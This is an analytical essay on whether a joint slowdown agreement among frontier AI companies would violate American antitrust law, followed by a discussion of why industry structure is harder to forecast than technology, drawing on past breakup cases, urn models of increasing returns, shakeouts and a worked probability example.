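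Proving an agreement may be the hardest part. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2007 because the customers had mainly shown that the companies behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons. The AI executives said more in public than the telephone companies had, but Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit him to any date or limit. The several weeks of contact that Lehane described would be much stronger evidence if the companies had discussed how fast to develop their models than if they had only compared safety tests.

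The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which means estimating how good their chatbots would have been without the agreement. Even a small loss could be expensive for the companies, because American law triples the damages in private antitrust cases. Suppose that ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and that the slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less. They would have lost $120 million a year, which a court would triple to $360 million.

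### Why agreements to slow down are suspect

Sellers in a price-fixing cartel also face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by undercutting the others, so they agree not to, and customers pay more. An agreement to produce less has the same effect because scarcity raises the price. American courts treat plain agreements of either kind as illegal in themselves, without asking whether the price was reasonable or the sellers had good intentions.

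Agreements to innovate less are rarer, but the objection is similar, since customers pay the same price for a worse product. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, whose agreements made cars dirtier, the AI companies want to make their products safer, but they could also be accused of agreeing to hold back a technology on which they would otherwise have competed.

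If a court does not condemn an agreement outright, it applies the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The defendants must then show that the agreement helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If the defendants succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit with less harm. Otherwise the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

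The AI companies would probably do well under this test if they had agreed only on a standard method for detecting dangerous behaviour. Customers could compare models more easily, and each company could still build whatever it liked. A joint promise not to train a more capable model for six months would be much harder to defend, because the companies compete mainly on capability. The four defendants would also struggle to deny that they have market power, since they include the makers of the strongest public models.

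### Professional Engineers and the safety defence

The obvious defence of a joint slowdown is that it would prevent disasters. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in 1978, in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

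The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition was generally good for the country, and a defendant could not ask a judge to reconsider that decision for its own industry. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that a restraint improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

Amodei's argument is close to the one the engineers lost. He thinks that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse. If an AI agent hijacks the internet, most of the people it harms will never have paid for an AI subscription. That is a good reason for a government to intervene, but it doesn't help defend a joint slowdown under the rule of reason, because protecting bystanders does not improve competition between chatbots.

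The companies could argue that safety is part of what their customers buy. If businesses are reluctant to use AI agents they cannot trust, a shared standard might increase sales and competition. The Court left some room for this argument by saying that professional rules could sometimes promote competition. The argument is stronger for a testing standard than for a limit on progress, because customers who wanted a safer, slower company could already choose one. That reasoning fails if customers cannot tell which companies are safe.

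### Business review letters and other routes

A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department then states whether it currently intends to sue, or declines to answer. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2000 and 2014, the Justice Department used business review letters to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks, and early in the Covid pandemic it answered requests within days.

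A favourable letter would make a government lawsuit unlikely and might influence a judge. But the department can change its position, and a letter does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. The government could issue Amodei's waiver quickly as such a letter, but it would normally need a statute to protect the companies from customer lawsuits.

The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, is one such statute. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The government would have to approve and supervise a slowdown agreement made under the Act, so officials would have much more control than if they did not participate, as Amodei suggested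 they need not.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about testing, incident reports and technical standards. But the existing routes to an agreement on the pace of development either leave the companies exposed to private suits or depend on an administration that had called their request moat-digging.

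### Arguments over an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. The most common answer was that the agencies should offer guidance and Congress should not pass an exemption, though the Chamber, which lobbies for business, did not give vote totals. Several experts suggested business review letters. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

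The experts disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety without an exemption. Another opposed an exemption because the government should regulate AI directly, arguing that the leading developers had already shown that their incentives would not lead them to protect the public. A third, citing *Professional Engineers*, warned that agencies and courts had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one expert thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

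Outside critics focused more on motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's lead. But Amodei may still be sincere, and a slowdown could both reduce the risk of a disaster and protect Anthropic's profits.

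The better argument for an exemption is that no company can slow down much without falling behind rivals that continue. Anthropic tested this to a small extent. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps need no waiver because Anthropic took them alone. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much further he thinks a company can go when its competitors have to do the same.

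A legal speed limit would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including this limit, risk assessments and embedded evaluators. It also says that complying with the legislation should not protect companies from ordinary liability for harm, a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. By then, Amodei was asking Congress for the kind of regulation that Ferguson had called a barrier to entry. That objection is much weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers.

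### Who foresaw the conflict

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield identified the problem in 2021 in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. Researchers had been proposing ways for AI companies to cooperate on safety, including audits, shared records of accidents and agreements to distribute very large profits. Hua and Belfield considered more than a dozen of these proposals and asked which might break competition law.

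One of the most sensitive commitments under antitrust law was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. When a company stops competing with the leader, customers have one fewer supplier to choose from, even if its reasons are good. Hua and Belfield suggested precautions, such as excluding commercially sensitive information from exchanges between competitors.

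Hua and Belfield were right that cooperation meant to make AI safer could expose companies to antitrust claims, and that the risk depended on the form of cooperation. Their forecast was conditional on companies cooperating in this way, which they did, at least in public, in September 2026. Hua and Belfield did not predict when this would happen, which companies would be involved or that paying subscribers would sue within a week. They also concentrated on European law, which explicitly allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress if consumers share the benefits and enough competition remains. The subscribers sued under American law, where Professional Engineers makes a safety defence harder.

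Anthropic also saw the problem early, asking regulators in a June 2023 policy statement, *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allowed. Instead, in December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Amodei asked for a waiver in 2026, three years after Anthropic raised the issue.

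The best-known AI scenarios, *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's account of a national project, make no forecast about antitrust liability for safety cooperation. The omission makes some sense within their stories, because a government that combines the laboratories itself can also arrange their legal protection. But neither covers what would happen if the companies wanted to slow down before the government was willing to help them.

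## Why industry structure is harder to forecast than technology

In 2021 Hua and Belfield identified an antitrust conflict five years before anyone sued over it. Few forecasters in the other seven cases did as well on a question about companies and the law.

| Case | Main forecast | What the technology did | What happened to the companies | Deciding event | Who foresaw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
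| Telephone network, 1967–84 | Digital networks would carry data and pictures | Networks became digital, but few people wanted picture calls | AT&T gave up its local companies | AT&T's settlement in January 1982 | Besen expected more entrants, but not a breakup |
| Computing, 1961–82 | Customers would share giant computers run as a utility | Small computers spread first, and remote computing returned decades later | IBM lost its dominance without a breakup | IBM let Microsoft sell its operating system to others | Fisher thought IBM's lead depended on its products, but did not name a successor |
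| Local telephone service, 1985–2006 | Radio and cable would end the local monopolies in the 1990s | Both did, but much later | Seven regional companies became three | No single event, but a 1996 law and a series of mergers | Shaw, in one of five scenarios |
| Microsoft and AOL, 1995–2003 | Microsoft would keep Windows' share and win browsers, and AOL might dominate video messaging | Many programs moved to the browser, and video calls became common | Microsoft stayed whole but later lost browsers, and AOL faded | The appeals ruling of June 2001 for Microsoft, and no single event for AOL | Fisher on Windows, and many observers on the appeal |
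| Platform companies, 1987–2026 | Electronic markets would favour small firms and remove middlemen | Online markets spread as expected | A handful of companies became the new middlemen | No single event, but courts have so far refused to break them up | Arthur, Shapiro and Varian expected dominant firms, but not which |
| Frontier AI companies, 2015–26 | Google would dominate, or the market would tend towards monopoly | Progress depended on computing power, as Karpathy expected | Several companies share the frontier, and two lead in sales | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, then rapid growth in revenue | Musk saw how much money a rival would need, but not who would provide it |
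| Government control of AI, 2024–26 | A national AI project would begin by about 2027 or 2028 | Coding agents spread quickly, as *AI 2027* predicted | The laboratories remain separate, and the Pentagon has banned one | Undecided | *AI 2027* foresaw military contracts, but not a laboratory that refused the terms |
| Joint slowdown of AI, 2021–26 | Cooperation on safety could break competition law | No technology forecast | The companies remain separate, and customers have sued them | Undecided | Hua and Belfield, and later Anthropic |

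Forecasters were mostly right about what the technology would do, though often wrong about when. In nearly every case, someone also foresaw part of what happened to the companies. But it was usually a different person each time, and among enough forecasters one will be right by luck. Hardly anyone predicted the event that decided the outcome.

The table probably makes industry structure look less predictable than it is, because these cases are well known for their upheavals. For example, a forecaster who predicted every year that the Bell System would survive another year would have been wrong only once.

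### Single decisions

Thousands of engineers contribute to a trend such as the falling cost of computing, and their successes and failures partly cancel out. Suppose that a hundred teams work independently, and that each expects to cut its costs by 20 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard deviation of their average is smaller by the square root of the number of teams:

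20/√100 = 2 percentage points.

A court case has a single outcome, so there is no average to forecast. If a judge has a 30 per cent chance of ordering a breakup, a forecaster who knows that probability exactly and predicts the more likely outcome will still be wrong three times in ten.

The Bell System fits this explanation best, because Baxter and Brown both doubted that a court would have ordered the breakup they agreed on. Microsoft stayed whole because an appeals court rejected a single breakup order. A company's own decision can matter just as much, as IBM found after it let Microsoft sell the same software to IBM's competitors. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth chose a ban when he could have tried to compel the company to supply its model.

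The explanation works less well where industry structure changed gradually. No single decision ended the local telephone monopolies or created the platform companies. Millions of households decided separately whether to give up their landlines, yet Huber expected serious competition about a decade too early. Averaging also fails when forecasters share a mistaken assumption. Those who relied on Grosch's law all expected computers to be larger than they became, so their errors did not cancel out.

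Court rulings may also change less than they appear to. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) argued that the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil had no discernible effect on output or prices. New oilfields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had already allowed competitors to enter the market. Standard Oil's competitors had about 15 per cent of the American market for refined products in 1899. By 1911 they supplied 34 per cent of the gasoline and nearly 70 per cent of the fuel oil. Crandall also thought that a simple FCC rule could have produced the benefits of the AT&T breakup.

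Crandall had consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting its own breakup order. But if he is right, someone who watched market shares could have foreseen the growth of competition without predicting court rulings, though they would still have been wrong about who owned the companies.

### Increasing returns and chance

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models competition between rival technologies and concludes that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict which will win. In a passage that the blog Snarkmarket quotes, Arthur suggested that there may be "theoretical limits, as well as practical ones" to economic prediction.

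A simple version uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. On each turn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. Each ball represents a customer and each colour a company, so a company with more customers is more likely to win the next one. After n draws the urn always contains n + 2 balls, so a forecaster who has to predict only the size of the market will always be right.

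The companies' shares are much less certain. The chance of drawing red twice in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of drawing blue twice is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For a larger number of draws, any particular order of k reds and n − k blues has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of exactly k reds is

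n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

The probability of drawing k reds does not depend on k, so every possible number of reds is equally likely. As the draws continue, the red share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 0.2 probability of ending above 0.8 and the same probability of ending below 0.2, so the probability that one colour ends with more than 80 per cent of the balls is 0.4. If the customers had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance that either company would win more than 80 of the first 100 would be less than one in a billion.

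Waiting makes the forecast much easier. Once the urn contains 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the red share will end up between 50 and 70 per cent. The early draws matter most because later ones do little to correct them. Arthur wrote in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small events "are not always averaged away".

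When increasing returns are strong enough, a forecaster can confidently predict a near-monopoly, but before the first sale can only guess which company will have it. Suppose each sale is a draw from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the chance of a second red after a first is 4/5, instead of the 2/3 it would be if the chance were proportional to the number itself. After two reds, the chance of a third is 9/10 instead of 3/4. Eventually every new draw is the same colour, and about 54 per cent of the time the colour drawn first is drawn every time after that.

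*Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies a wide class of urns like this one, in which the chance of adding a colour is a non-linear function of its share. It finds that such a process typically has several possible final structures, and that early random fluctuations determine which one emerges.

The platform companies fit this explanation well, since economists could predict that some firms would dominate but not which ones. Windows also fits, because Microsoft got its early lead through a contract with IBM.

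AOL lost ground in instant messaging despite its large lead. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a lead can grow among railway track gauges because a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it. Messaging was different because people could easily use two services, whereas a railway cannot easily run the same train on two gauges.

Browsers and frontier AI do not fit Arthur's urn model well either, because the leader in each market lost first place. The model never adds a ball of a new colour, so it leaves out entrants such as Chrome and Claude, which joined markets that already had leaders. Increasing returns also explain little about the end of the Bell System, which depended on government policy from the beginning.

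### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of industry structure can prompt people to change the outcome. After Gates warned in 1995 that Netscape threatened Windows, Microsoft worked hard to stop Netscape, so nobody can tell whether he was right. The FCC predicted that AOL might dominate video messaging, then restricted AOL's service. OpenAI's founders started a competitor to Google partly to prevent it from dominating AI, which made that dominance less likely.

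Responses like these can make an accurate public forecast impossible. Suppose that a company has a 70 per cent chance of dominating a market if regulators do nothing and a 20 per cent chance if they intervene, and that they intervene whenever a respected forecaster puts the chance above 50 per cent. Any forecast she publishes will then be wrong, because a number above 50 leads regulators to intervene, which makes the true chance 20 per cent, while a number of 50 or below leaves it at 70 per cent.

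The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist if people respond to it smoothly. Suppose that the true chance starts at 70 per cent and falls by half a point for every point in the published forecast, p. An accurate forecast then has to satisfy

p = 70 − 0.5p,

which gives about 47 per cent. An agency either sues or does not, but its chance of suing may rise gradually as its staff become more worried, so real cases could resemble either version. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both probabilities with their conditions: 70 per cent if regulators do nothing and 20 per cent if they intervene.

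Some forecasts become more likely to come true because people act on them. The British Post Office forecast which exchanges it would install, and it could then install them. Anthropic's prediction that nobody would catch up with the leaders of 2025 and 2026 gave investors a reason to fund those leaders, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

Technology forecasts influence people too. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip manufacturers planned their research around his forecast, which helped it come true. Few people wanted to stop chips from improving, but competitors and regulators often want to stop a company from dominating its market.

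This explanation adds little in the Bell System case, because nobody had published an influential forecast of the breakup for AT&T to act on. It applies to IBM only if Wu is right that the government's suit made the company more cautious. There is no good evidence yet that *AI 2027* changed what anyone in government did.

### Questions that nobody asked

Forecasters may have missed changes in industry structure because their clients and employers rarely asked about them. Kahn and Wiener concentrated on the technology, as did Baer and, until about 1980, the Post Office's planners.

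This is a much better explanation for forecasts that omit industry structure than for forecasts that get it wrong. Huber, Fisher, Schmalensee and the FCC had to answer questions about structure, and their results were mixed even though they knew a great deal about the companies. Korinek and Vipra chose to write about structure, as did Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* covers it too.

Many forecasters of industry structure also had an interest in the answer, including Huber, Anthropic and both economists in the Microsoft case. A forecaster of optical fibre could be biased too, but had less reason to favour a particular company.

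A fair test of whether industry structure is harder to forecast than technology would be to ask the same people technical and legal questions with the same deadlines and score the answers the same way. The best-known results cannot settle this. Kahn and Wiener did much better on computing and communication than Tetlock's experts did on political and economic events, but Kahn and Wiener chose their own subjects, while Tetlock's experts answered set questions. Kahn and Wiener also had thirty-three years for each prediction to come true.

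Court rulings can be fairly predictable once a case exists. Theodore Ruger, Andrew Martin and colleagues tested predictions of how the US Supreme Court would rule in its 2002 term. A statistical model that used six facts about each case got 75 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for legal experts. The Court overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review, so always predicting a reversal would also have done fairly well. But someone in 1967 trying to foresee the Bell System's breakup would also have had to predict that the government would sue.

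### Regular patterns in shakeouts

Some changes in industry structure follow patterns that forecasters can use. In many new industries the number of firms rises for years and then drops sharply, which economists call a shakeout. The Open University's *Live fast, die young* compares two American examples. Car manufacturers peaked at 271 firms in 1909, and personal computer manufacturers peaked at 286 in 1987. Both industries took only 10 to 15 years to grow from infancy to these peaks.

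*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997; summarised on AcaWiki) examines sharp shakeouts in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Early entrants came to dominate these industries, and individual innovations rarely stood out from the general advance of the technology. No theory fitted all the evidence, but the best supported one was that research gives large firms increasing returns.

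A large firm can spread the cost of research over more sales. An improvement that costs F to develop and saves c per unit pays for itself only if the firm sells more than F/c units. If F is $1 million and c is $1, a firm that sells two million units gains $1 million, while a firm that sells 200,000 loses $800,000. The larger firm can therefore afford more improvements and lower prices, until small firms leave and newcomers stop trying to enter the market.

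Anyone who knew this pattern in 1987 could have predicted that most personal computer manufacturers would disappear, even without knowing which. The date of the shakeout and the final number of firms are harder to predict. Shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology advances quickly, but Klepper and Graddy emphasise in *The Evolution of New Industries and the Determinants of Market Structure* (1990) that chance events also affect how many firms survive and how large they become.

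Governments can also affect which companies survive. In *Shakeout in the Early Commercial Airframe Industry*, Jaworski and Smyth found that manufacturers with bomber contracts in the Second World War were more likely to have a share of the commercial market afterwards, even after accounting for the characteristics of their planes. A forecaster in 1938 who knew everything about the planes would have missed part of the reason some manufacturers survived.

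An early fall in the number of firms can also mislead forecasters. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* describes a "mini shakeout" in which the number drops sharply while an industry is still emerging, then rises to a final peak before the main shakeout. The number of AI developers kept rising after cloud companies absorbed the teams of three of them in 2024, though an observer might reasonably have taken those deals as the start of the main shakeout.

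### How often monopolization cases end in a breakup

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. *Failed Expectations* (Kovacic, 1989) counted 145 federal suits challenging monopoly power since 1890, including nine against groups of firms. The government obtained substantial divestiture in 34 of the 145, meaning that a firm had to give up a significant part of its business. In 1976, the legal scholar Richard Posner had found 24 among 118 cases, apparently using a stricter definition. Crandall counted only cases that the government won or settled.

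| Count | Cases | Ended in divestiture or dissolution | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovacic | 145 federal suits, 1890 to the late 1980s | 34 | 23 per cent |
| Posner | 118 Justice Department suits decided or settled by 1974 | 24 | 20 per cent |
| Crandall | 336 civil cases won or settled, 1890 to 1996 | 63 | 19 per cent |

These rates are close partly by coincidence. Kovacic included suits that the government lost, while Crandall left them out and included many small cases against price-fixing groups. Crandall reported 95 structural remedies, but 32 of them only limited what a firm could do, for example by keeping it out of certain businesses.

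In 43 of the 63 break-ups Crandall examined, the defendants had coordinated with each other, and the courts often dissolved a trade association, such as one for barbers' suppliers. Another 17 involved companies that had grown through mergers. Only three involved single firms that had neither gained power through mergers nor conspired with competitors: AT&T, IBM in a suit from 1952, and the Kansas City Star, a newspaper. This count doesn't show how often courts break up such firms, because it leaves out similar firms that stayed whole. But it suggests that a court would find it easier to undo SpaceX's purchase of Cursor than to divide Anthropic, which grew mostly on its own.

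The rate has also changed over time. Kovacic found that most of the suits came in three waves, from 1904 to 1920, 1937 to 1956 and 1969 to 1982. The early suits usually ended in a structural remedy. He names a dozen suits from the last wave, and only those against AT&T and Sunkist, a citrus growers' cooperative, ended in substantial divestiture.

In March 1982, two months after the AT&T settlement, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that the "era of the big antitrust case is over". Kovacic disagreed. He had noticed that each wave of big cases followed years of lenient enforcement, and he predicted that breaking up dominant firms would again become a significant policy concern in the Sherman Act's second century, which began in 1990. He was proved right when the government sued Microsoft in 1998, although his prediction covered a hundred years.

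The cycles may now be shorter. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Charting a Center-Left Course for Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) calls volatility an "uncomfortable reality" of American antitrust, which it describes as susceptible to ideological swings. This volatility makes long cases especially hard to predict, because the officials who finish a case may not be the ones who started it. Kovacic notes that the IBM suit lasted through five presidencies.

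The government's suit against Microsoft, its two against Google and the FTC's against Meta have not produced a breakup. If each had a 23 per cent chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of no breakups in four cases would be

(1 − 34/145)⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Four failures are therefore weak evidence that the rate has fallen, and the judges' reasons are better evidence. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticises Judge Brinkema for faulting the government for not securing a buyer for Google's advertising exchange. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit to buying the business before examining it. Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying. A forecaster can check both points before the next ruling.

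The outcome can also depend on which government brings the case. The Justice Department settled with Live Nation, the concert company, mid-trial and let it keep its ticket seller, Ticketmaster. The states continued the case and won before a jury. The department argues that its deal will help artists and venues much faster than any remedy the states could obtain, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reports that state attorneys general still want a breakup. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) lists their breakup trial among the legal actions the company faces in 2027.

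American rates may be a poor guide to other countries. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission took the opposite view from Judge Brinkema of the same conduct by Google, holding that only selling part of Google's services would solve the problem.

### A worked forecast about control of AI

Suppose someone predicts, "If one company takes over frontier AI, the government will break it up." Nobody could score this, because it has no definition of a takeover, no named government and no date. A forecaster can fix these problems by splitting the prediction into steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates of what will happen.

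| Step | Illustrative probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company earns more than 60 per cent of worldwide revenue from frontier models in both 2029 and 2030 | 25 per cent | Shakeouts suggest fewer firms in the long run, but give no rate for a share this large |
| If so, the US government files a monopolization case against it by the end of 2033 | 50 per cent | It sued AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta, but this list omits dominant firms that it left alone |
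| If it sues, the case ends in substantial divestiture | 20 per cent | The three historical counts give 19 to 23 per cent |
| If so, the divestiture takes effect by the end of 2040 | 60 per cent | AT&T's took just over nine years from the filing of the suit, and the Google search case is still on appeal after six |

The chance that all four things happen is

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.015,

or 1.5 per cent. The original prediction, however, was about what would happen if one company did take over. That answer leaves out the first step and comes to 6 per cent. With these numbers, there is also a 23.5 per cent chance that one company reaches the threshold and no court has broken it up by the end of 2040.

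The forecaster can update the calculation as events occur. The chance of a breakup by 2040 rises from 1.5 to 6 per cent if a company passes the threshold, and to 12 per cent if the government then sues. These figures hold only if nothing else has changed. A suit filed in 2031 would leave more time for a breakup than one filed in 2033, so it should raise the probability further.

The third step depends most on which past cases the forecaster considers comparable. If the dominant company had grown without mergers, Crandall's findings might justify lowering the probability from 20 to 5 per cent, and the chance of a breakup after a takeover would fall from 6 to 1.5 per cent. If it had bought its main competitors, 30 per cent might be more reasonable, and the chance would be 9 per cent. Publishing each step lets readers see that their disagreement is about which cases are comparable, not about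 AI.

Probabilities taken from separate sources should be checked to see that they are consistent with each other before they go in the table. An administration that is keen to sue may also be more determined to seek a breakup, but its successor may settle, as happened with Microsoft. The forecaster could add a step for a change of administration and estimate the chance of divestiture separately for each outcome of that step.

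A breakup is also only one way for a company to lose control of frontier AI. It could fall behind, as IBM did in personal computers, or the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct its computing capacity. Forecasting either one requires its own series of steps, and there are far fewer past peacetime government takeovers of technology companies from which to calculate a base rate. If no company passes the 60 per cent threshold, the forecaster can score only the first of the four steps.
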